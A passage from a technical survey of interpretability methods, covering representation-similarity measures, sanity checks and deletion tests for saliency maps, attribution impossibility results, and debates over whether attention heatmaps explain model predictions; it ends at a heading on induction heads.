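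*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection, which applies to both the Platonic and the Aristotelian hypothesis. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, and they may be only loosely related to the input. Two models might both pair a photograph of a car with another vehicle because the dataset contains nothing closer. In a dataset of millions, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car.

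Koepke and colleagues found such a divergence when they searched larger datasets for neighbours. With k fixed at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 inputs to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger datasets, so dataset size alone doesn't explain the drop. When the researchers instead set k to 1% of the dataset, the overlap between vision and language models remained stable. The two kinds of model seem to group inputs into similar broad categories but arrange the inputs within those categories differently.

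An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a dataset of that size, so the shared structure is real but coarse. Short captions don't fully explain the disagreement. Longer captions improved the match on other measures, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words and left a clear gap.

The trend of similarity rising with model ability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models, including recent ones, with a fixed vision model. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models' similarity to the vision model levelled off. The trend partly continued when the tests were closer to predicting text.

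*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain it, because a representation also depends on the data. In the experiment with 15 million inputs, for example, the overlap fell by a factor of about 17 even though the models were the same.

### Bright blocks from a few images

A few inputs can also dominate a heatmap. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used CKA to compare every pair of layers within an image classifier. In wide or deep networks, a long run of layers had very similar representations, which appeared as a large bright square on the heatmap. The square appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied.

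Two networks can have similar internal heatmaps for different reasons, so the resemblance doesn't show that they learned the same structure. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the networks directly, the layers inside one network's block didn't match those inside the other's, though layers outside the blocks were often similar across networks. A universality claim therefore needs a heatmap that compares one network's layers with the other's.

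The researchers traced the blocks to the first principal component, which explained most of the variance in those layers. CKA gives large components disproportionate weight because it squares their variances. Suppose one component explains half the variance in two layers and is identical in both, while the other half is spread evenly over 500 unrelated components in each. The CKA would be about 0.998, even though half of each layer's variance is unrelated to the other layer.

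Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith later found that a small group of images produced this component (*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, 2022). They had much larger activations than the rest and shared a simple property, such as background colour. In one training run these images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones, which explains why the blocks didn't match. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, while a plain white one had much less effect.

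When the researchers removed the 10% of images that contributed most to the component, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1% was enough. Randomly changing the colours of the training images also made the blocks fainter.

One way to check for this problem is to remove the inputs with the largest activations and redraw the heatmap. Neighbour overlap also offers some protection, because it counts every input equally. Correcting for width doesn't solve the problem, since the block appeared even though Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased version of CKA. A permutation test probably wouldn't solve it either, because the same images dominate every layer in the block. Shuffling would break this real match, so the block's original scores would remain far above the threshold.

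The blocks did mean something. In the earlier study, removing some of the layers in a block hardly reduced accuracy, so those layers probably did little that the network needed. But the heatmap alone couldn't show that the similarity came from a few images with blue backgrounds.

Large components also affect comparisons between images and text. Koepke and colleagues found that three components made up 80% of the weight in CKA on a set of photographs and captions. The similarity between vision and language models was 83–92% of the similarity between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by representational similarity analysis, which compares the order of all the distances.

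### Shared neighbours and shared algorithms

Some universality claims pass these tests. Models trained on the same type of input often match in detail on which inputs they represent as similar, and vision and language models match on broad categories. The evidence doesn't show that vision and language models are converging on a single representation, because they share little fine detail and the upward trend in their similarity has levelled off on several tests.

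Even perfect agreement on neighbours wouldn't show that two models use the same algorithm. CKA and neighbour overlap compare how activations are arranged at particular layers, and different calculations can produce or use the same arrangement. If the circles in the Clock and Pizza networks had the same order and spacing, both scores would be 1 for the embeddings, although one network adds angles and the other averages points. Similarly, two image classifiers might group photographs by species near the output, even if one relied mainly on shape and the other on texture.

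A low similarity score, like a high one, is weak evidence about the algorithms two models use. Koepke and colleagues cite research in which models behaved alike even though their internal representations were misaligned.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique of the Platonic hypothesis, argues that some of the reported similarity may come from spurious correlations and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks. One way to do this is model stitching, which Huh and colleagues describe. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one model, convert the result with a simple learned transformation, and feed it into the later layers of another. If the combined model performs well, that is stronger evidence of compatibility than a bright heatmap cell, because it shows that the later layers can use the information the early layers produced.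 The early layers of the two models may still compute that information in different ways.

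## Does a saliency map depend on what the model has learned?

Some saliency maps change completely when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones, but others hardly change. Those that hardly change mostly show the input, so they can't support a claim about what the model learned. Even a map that does change may not highlight the parts of the input the model uses. To test that, researchers have to alter the highlighted parts and measure the effect on the output.

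### Six ways to make a map

Most saliency methods start from S(x), the score an image classifier gives to one class for the image x. The classifiers in this section are mostly convolutional networks, which apply small pattern detectors called filters to every patch of an image. A ReLU usually follows each filter and replaces its negative outputs with zero.

The simplest map is the gradient:

gradient map = ∂S/∂x

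A gradient saliency map shows, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. The map usually looks noisy, and it can miss pixels that matter. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays constant. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower the score.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value:

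gradient times input = x × ∂S/∂x

These maps look sharper because they take on the shapes in the image. In the example, however, the result is still zero.

Integrated gradients solves this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, usually a black image, to x:

integrated gradients = (x − b) × average of ∂S/∂x between b and x

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. The pixel therefore gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the amount it adds to the score. In any model, the values for all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(b).

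SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging a map over N copies of the image, each with different random noise g added:

SmoothGrad = (1/N) × Σ map(x + g)

Guided backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. The ordinary calculation works backwards from the score to the pixels, and each ReLU blocks the signal if its unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals:

signal passed back = signal received if the unit was active and the signal is positive, otherwise 0

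Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter k produces a coarse grid of activations A(k). It averages the gradient of the score over that grid to get a weight α(k) for the filter, then combines the grids:

Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ α(k) × A(k))

Grad-CAM gives a coarse patch of colour. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the patch by the guided backpropagation map.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

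In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether saliency maps depend on the model. The first replaces trained weights with random ones. Its cascading version starts at the output and randomizes one block of layers after another until no trained weights remain, recalculating the map at each step. Its layer-wise version randomizes a single layer and leaves the others intact.

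In the second test, the researchers trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it predicted those labels for more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only memorize the labels, and it did no better than chance on new images. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't explain how images relate to their labels.

The weight test covered Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The researchers used four measures of similarity between maps:

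- the rank correlation between pixel values, with their signs
- the rank correlation after removing the signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows
- the correlation between summaries of the directions of edges in each map

All four were close to zero when the researchers compared a real map with random noise.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomized. On X-rays of children's hands, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and one with entirely random weights. Its maps changed when the network was trained on shuffled labels, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible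 to a reader.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. After the researchers randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and similarity scores that ignored the signs of the maps' values stayed high. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomized the top layers.

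Multiplying by the input can produce this result. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0). If we multiply the image by two unrelated sets of random gradients drawn from a bell curve, the two products have a correlation of about zero. Their absolute values have a correlation of about 0.58, because both products are zero at the same black pixels.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The output closely resembled a guided backpropagation map and often highlighted features that a person would consider relevant to the class. The researchers explained part of the resemblance using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern of activity, and therefore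 the gradient, is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. The argument has three steps:

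1. About half of the random filters respond to any given patch of the image. These filters differ widely, but their average has the same pattern as the patch.
2. The ordinary gradient adds up the responding filters, each multiplied by a weight from the next layer. The weights are positive or negative at random, so the filters cancel out and leave noise.
3. Guided backpropagation sets the negative weights to zero. If the weights have a standard deviation of c, their average rises from zero to about 0.4c. The filters no longer cancel out, so their sum resembles the patch, and all the patches together redraw the image.

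The patches must be small, because a few hundred filters can cover the possible patterns in a small patch but not in a whole image. Guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat in a random network with 256 filters, but only noise in a random network where every unit was connected to the whole image, even with 4,096 units.

The theory also explains why the maps do not depend on the class. Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16, a trained classifier, labelled it a busby (a kind of fur hat). The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map remained almost the same.

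However, their experiments also show that guided backpropagation depends somewhat on the weights. It redrew every detail of the image when VGG-16 had random weights, but left out much of the background when the weights were trained, because trained filters respond mainly to particular patterns such as edges. The map hardly changed when the researchers kept the trained convolutional layers and randomized only the later ones. Guided backpropagation can therefore show something about which patterns the convolutional layers detect, but very little about how the later layers use them to choose a class.

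### A test that depends on the task

The conclusion about guided backpropagation may also depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network uses the digit, and a random network responds mostly to the digit because the rest of the image is black. Correct maps for the two networks could therefore look alike, so their similarity wouldn't show that the saliency method ignores the model. The choice of task is a confounder because it determines both the images and what a trained network learns.

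Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a correct map would have to differ from a random network's map. In one, they added shapes to pictures of digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon. The label was always one of five fixed classes, including espresso, so the network could ignore the other photograph.

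Guided backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random network. The plain gradient also passed, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. They judged example maps by eye, so their results show that guided backpropagation can pass but not how reliably it does.

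These results are compatible with those of Nie and colleagues. A network that learns to ignore baboons may stop detecting them, and guided backpropagation would then leave out the baboon whichever class the researcher asked about. The method could therefore pass the test with two photographs and still be useless for explaining why the network chose "espresso" over "banana".

### Noise and unchanged layers

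Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that guided backpropagation did well on a different kind of test. They replaced the 30 regions of an image with the highest scores in a saliency map, one at a time, with a blurred copy and measured how far the classifier's score fell. On 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions.

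They identified two reasons why the weight test gave a different ranking. The first is that SSIM rewards noise. For two maps A and B, it includes the factor

(2 × cov(A,B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that produced random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score on the weight test. In deep networks the plain gradient behaves much like noise, which may account for some of its success.

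The second reason is that cascading randomization starts at the output, so the earlier layers are still trained for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch can't affect the output, whatever the later weights are. A faithful map should therefore leave it blank both before and after the later layers are randomized. Strongly active units also tend to remain important. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as every unit in the other. Under random weights, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

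Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. This was the correct result, because the model's behaviour had barely changed either. They conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a map at all, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass.

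### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions of the randomization test. The "smooth" version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and it randomizes the network from the first layer upwards. Averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as expected if noise had helped them. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34, so noise probably explains only part of the original differences.

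The "efficient" version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values in each map into bins, calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, and measures how much the entropy rises when all the weights are random:

score = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, for example, the score is 0.25. This score avoids SSIM's bias towards noise, but a histogram doesn't record where the values are. If all the colour in a map moved from a dog to the grass without changing in strength, the score would be zero.

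Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient in the efficient version, reversing the 2018 result. The researchers also included maps of pure noise, which should rank last. The noise usually ranked lower than it had in the original test, but in some settings it still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one version of LRP. A separate check measured how consistently each test responded to small and large disturbances. One of the new versions did best in all 16 settings, though often by less than the variation between runs.

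Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested produced maps that changed to some degree when they randomized the model, so every method passes if any change counts. Even random noise can pass on that basis. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls sensitivity to the weights necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. A map can't explain a model's behaviour if it stays the same when that behaviour changes, but a map that does change may still highlight the wrong things.

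### Text and newer models

The test has given different results for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, compared integrated gradients with and without the multiplier (x − b). On images, leaving out the multiplier cut the SSIM between the original and randomized maps by almost half, which confirms that it carries the image's outline into the map. On BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the similarity was close to zero with or without the multiplier.

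The researchers attribute this to how they scored words. They calculated each token's score by adding up the importance of all the numbers in its vector. Positive and negative values largely cancelled, which removed the effect of the multiplier. A token map is therefore less likely than an image map to be a copy of the input. But noise would also give a similarity near zero, so the result doesn't show that the maps highlighted the right words.

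Researchers have also extended the test to other kinds of model and explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to networks that locate objects in images and reported that the explanations of one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, the test can work for any kind of explanation if there is a suitable way to measure similarity.

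*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that explains why a model represents two inputs as similar or different. Using pictures of a bee and a fly, the researchers randomized the layers in sequence from either end of the network. The rank correlation with the original map stayed between −0.24 and 0.30, and they concluded that the maps depend strongly on the model. But when they randomized one layer at a time, the correlation was above 0.3 for eight of the eleven layers and reached 0.92 for one. The method may be insensitive to that layer, or the layer may have little effect on the model's output. Measuring how much the output changed would help distinguish these explanations.

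### Removing what the map highlights

A deletion test checks a map against the trained model's behaviour. Researchers rank the parts of an input by their scores on the map, remove the highest-ranked parts first, and record the model's output after each removal. If the map highlights the evidence the model uses, the model's score for the class should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, so the class score should rise quickly. Binder and colleagues used a form of deletion test.

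The results mean little without a random map for comparison. Suppose that removing the 10% of an image that the saliency map ranks highest lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.90 to 0.40. If removing a random 10% lowers it to 0.45, the highest-ranked parts matter almost no more than random ones. If random removal lowers it only to 0.85, the highest-ranked parts are probably important to the prediction. The random map should remove pieces of the same size and shape, because scattered pixels and one large square damage an image in different ways. An edge detector is a stricter control, since objects usually have more edges than their backgrounds do.

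A correct map can also do badly on a deletion test if the image contains redundant evidence. Suppose a dog's face and body are each enough for the classifier to recognize the dog. Removing the face then hardly lowers the score, even though the model uses it. An insertion test would show that the face is enough by itself, so it is worth running both tests.

The main objection to these tests is that the altered images are unlike anything in the training data. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs may respond unpredictably to one with grey squares in it, so a fall in the score could come from the squares rather than from the missing evidence. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches because these keep the colours of the original, but they acknowledge that different replacements give different results.

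Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include this objection in their definition of a faithful explanation, which has two conditions:

- Agreement: the importance scores predict how much the output changes when someone intervenes, within a stated margin of error.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the altered inputs used in the intervention.

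They argue that gradients can fail the first condition, because a gradient describes a tiny change while people usually want to know what happens if a word or object is absent. Deletion tests on an ordinary model can fail the second. Their own language model, Steerling-8B, learned by predicting randomly masked tokens, so it has had plenty of practice with missing words. They define the importance of a token as

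importance = logit with the token − logit with the token masked

where the logit is the model's score for the output in question.

This handles the problem of unfamiliar inputs well, but two other problems remain. The model learns in training to guess masked words, so it may infer a masked "France" from a nearby mention of Paris. A small change in the logit then doesn't show that the word was irrelevant. The scores for single tokens also don't determine the effect of masking several tokens together. If either of two words is enough for an answer, each can have an importance of zero even though masking both would change the answer.

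### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Some of the most popular methods also have a mathematical limit. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the same score as it would from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

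An example with a single feature shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2, and consider two models:

- Model A's output is always equal to the feature, so it rises from 0 to 2.
- Model B's output rises from 0 to 4 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily and reaches 2 when the feature is 2.

Any complete method gives the feature a score of 2 in both models, because both outputs are 2 higher than at the baseline. But if the feature increases slightly from 2, model A's output rises and model B's falls. So a positive score doesn't show whether increasing a feature will raise the output. A score of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant either, because the output can rise and then return to its starting value as the feature changes.

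Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general for flexible models such as neural networks. No rule that uses the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing across all the models in question. This matters for studies like one they cite, which treated SHAP-type scores near zero as a sign that a clinical trial eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

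The theorem concerns the worst case, and these methods may do better on trained models. But Bilodeau and colleagues showed in experiments on eight standard datasets that the methods can also fail on average. The plain gradient is correct for very small changes, since it is +1 for model A and −2 for model B. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times on altered inputs. This is more direct than a saliency map, although the altered inputs must be realistic.

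### Finding cues that nobody expected

Saliency maps would be especially useful for safety if they revealed that a model relies on something it shouldn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this on models trained on images with planted misleading cues, after confirming that the models relied on those cues. The explanations were ineffective when the person using them didn't know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also raised false alarms by suggesting that models relied on a cue when they didn't.

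*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation do this. Even so, given the false alarms, researchers should run an experiment before concluding that the model depends on a highlighted region.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, published in 2019 by Lapuschkin and colleagues, describes a well-known success for saliency maps. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to examine an image classifier that recognized horses well. On some photographs, the map highlighted a small text tag in the corner naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had this tag.

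The researchers then tested the idea by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse. The map helped the researchers decide what to test, but these two edits provided the strong evidence that the classifier relied on the tag.

The tag was also an unusually easy cue to find. It was small, readable and separate from the horse, so researchers could tell from the highlighted region what to remove. If a classifier relied on a blurred background, even a perfect map would only highlight the background. Researchers would still have to test separately whether the model was using the blur, the colour, the texture or the scene.

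## Does an attention heatmap show which inputs the model used?

An attention heatmap shows how a head divides its weight among the tokens, but not how much information it takes from each one or whether that information affects the answer. A token can receive most of the weight and contribute almost nothing. However, researchers have used attention patterns to find mechanisms that later experiments supported, so a heatmap can be useful evidence about what a particular head does.

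### What the weights leave out

For each token i, an attention head compares a query vector q(i) with a key vector k(j) from every token j that it can draw on. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one:

α(i,j) = exp( q(i)·k(j) / √d ) / Σ exp( q(i)·k(m) / √d )

Here d is the number of coordinates in each query and key, and the sum runs over all the available tokens m. The head's output is then

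output(i) = Σ α(i,j) × f(x(j))

where x(j) is the current vector for token j and f is a learned transformation. The result f(x(j)) is the token's value vector, which holds the information the head can take from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a heatmap shows only the weights α and ignores the lengths of the value vectors.

Suppose a head draws on three tokens in a short film review, and the value vectors have two coordinates:

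| Token | Weight | Value vector | Contribution to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) |
| "dreadful" | 0.15 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.60) |
| "film" | 0.05 | (2, 0) | (0.10, 0) |

The output is (0.18, 0.60). The heatmap would show 80% of the weight on the start marker, but the marker supplies only about 10% of the total length of the contributions, while "dreadful" supplies 77%.

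The marker still affects the output, because its weight leaves less for the other tokens. If researchers set its weight to zero and rescale the others to add up to one, "dreadful" gets 0.75 and "film" gets 0.25. The output becomes (0.5, 3.0), about five times as long as before. How much a token contributes is therefore different from how much the output changes when someone removes it, and the heatmap doesn't show either one.

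Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each weighted value vector, α × f(x), instead of the attention weight α alone. They tested this on BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT's heads often give very large weights to a separator token that marks the end of a passage, but the weighted vectors for that token were short. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its value vector was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the separators' weights hardly affected BERT's predictions.

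The correction also helped on a task with known answers. Kobayashi and colleagues used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to its German counterpart. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with the weights and 25.0% with the weighted vectors. But even a long weighted vector may not affect the model's output, because other heads can cancel it out or later layers may not use it.

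### Attention sinks

The start marker in the example is an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of weight although it carries little content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that in Llama-2-7B, the heads in all but the first two layers concentrated on the first token.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested whether the content of the first tokens mattered by limiting how much text Llama-2-13B could draw on. With only the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 5,158, so its predictions were nearly useless. When the model kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60. The model therefore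 needed some tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which ones.

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to one. The head must therefore put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. They argue that it goes to the first tokens because every later token can attend to them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. Sinks did not appear in models with up to a billion parameters when they used a form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to one.

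Sinks may also be useful to the model. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks stop the vectors of different tokens from blending too much. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how much this affected other tokens' vectors. The effect was much larger when they had removed the start marker.

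One head in Gemma's first layer puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the start marker. The start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head has almost no effect unless the previous token is an apostrophe. In Llama 3.1 405B, Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt went to the start marker. A reader who took those weights as a ranking of importance would conclude that the model used little of the rest of the prompt.

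Sinks can also make two models look more alike than they are. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that sinks appear even in small language models and with many kinds of input, so a bright first column in both models' heatmaps is weak evidence of any more specific similarity.

### Mixing across layers

The rows and columns of an attention heatmap are usually labeled with words. These labels are accurate in the first layer, where each vector stands for one token. After that, every attention layer adds information from other tokens to each vector. A head in layer 20 that puts its weight on the position of "dog" may be collecting information that earlier layers moved there from the rest of the sentence.

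In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how language models represent relations such as the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog". By the middle layers, the vector at each token's position had become much less similar to the original token's vector. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, the heatmaps still seemed to show linguistic structure. A heatmap that looks linguistically sensible is therefore weak evidence that an attention head represents the relation a reader sees in it.

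These results are a reason for caution, but Abdelhalim and colleagues report them without figures. A vector can also stop resembling the original token and still contain the information needed to identify it. The results show that the word labels are unreliable in later layers, but not that they are always wrong.

### Is attention an explanation?

The best-known dispute about attention heatmaps began before most researchers had turned to transformers. It mainly concerned recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. An attention layer near the end combined the vectors for all the words into a single vector, which the network used to classify the text.

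Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

To check the first condition, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with how much the output changed when they left out a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On messages about hockey or baseball, τ was about 0.1. The rankings from gradients and from leaving out words generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention.

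The agreement was much better when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent part with a simple network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, τ rose to about 0.65. A recurrent network mixes information from each word into the vectors of its neighbours, and the improvement suggests that this mixing caused a large part of the earlier disagreement.

For the second condition, they kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. In one negative review, most of the weight was on "waste". They found an alternative pattern that put most of it on "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was medical notes from patients with diabetes, where changing the weights often did change the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

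Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with other measures but disputed the argument from alternative patterns. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the attention weights or searched automatically for new ones, separately for each text and without retraining the network, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. The film reviews in the dataset average 179 words, and the network only has to reduce each one to a single number, so it isn't surprising that many weightings give the same result. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

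As a baseline, they first trained the networks with equal weights on every word. The networks' F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes but by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts. Learned attention weights hardly improved classification of the news texts, so alternative attention patterns there are weak evidence about attention in general.

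They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random seed. The attention patterns were similar on short film reviews but varied a great deal on notes from patients without diabetes, so large differences between patterns were normal for those notes. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found very unstable attention on the diabetes data. When a patient has no sign of diabetes, the notes may contain no particular word for the network to focus on.

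Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. The training minimized

loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where a larger λ gives more importance to changing the attention. On all four remaining datasets, they obtained substantially different attention with about the same F1 score, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. Alternative explanations therefore exist even when a trained model has to produce them.

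Finally, they gave several sets of attention weights to a simpler network that looked at each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
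| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than equal weights on every dataset, which is good evidence against the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. On three of the four datasets, the alternative weights were much less useful. But this test measures whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, not whether the recurrent network based its decision on them.

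### What happens when researchers remove the weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention weights by erasure. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the classification changed. This is an easier test for attention to pass because it measures only which vectors matter to the attention layer's output, regardless of what those vectors contain.

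In networks that assigned weights to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84–90% of texts, neither removal changed the classification. This may be because several sentences each contained enough evidence.

The researchers therefore removed vectors one after another until the classification changed. If the weights rank importance well, removing the highest-weighted vectors first should change it after few removals. This order took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the vectors by gradient often took fewer still. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In networks without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

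Serrano and Smith's results are evidence against using attention weights to find the smallest set of inputs that a decision depends on, though the weights still contain some information about which inputs matter. Jain and Wallace's results are evidence against a stronger claim, that the heatmap shows the only possible reason for a prediction.

These figures don't apply directly to current language models, because a transformer has many attention heads in each of many layers, and each token's vector also has a path that bypasses attention. Mixing is probably still a problem, since every layer mixes information between tokens again.

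Researchers sometimes check heatmaps against human judgement. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders in Natural Language Inference* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) used pairs of sentences in which people had highlighted the words that show one sentence follows from the other. A recurrent network's attention weights matched these highlights only loosely, and less well than a simple rule that picked out words with similar meanings in both sentences.

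Agreement with people measures how plausible a heatmap is, which can differ from how faithfully it shows what the model used. In this dataset, for example, words about animals and the outdoors are unusually common when one sentence follows from the other. If a network relied on this correlation, a faithful heatmap would highlight those words and look wrong to most readers.

### Induction heads

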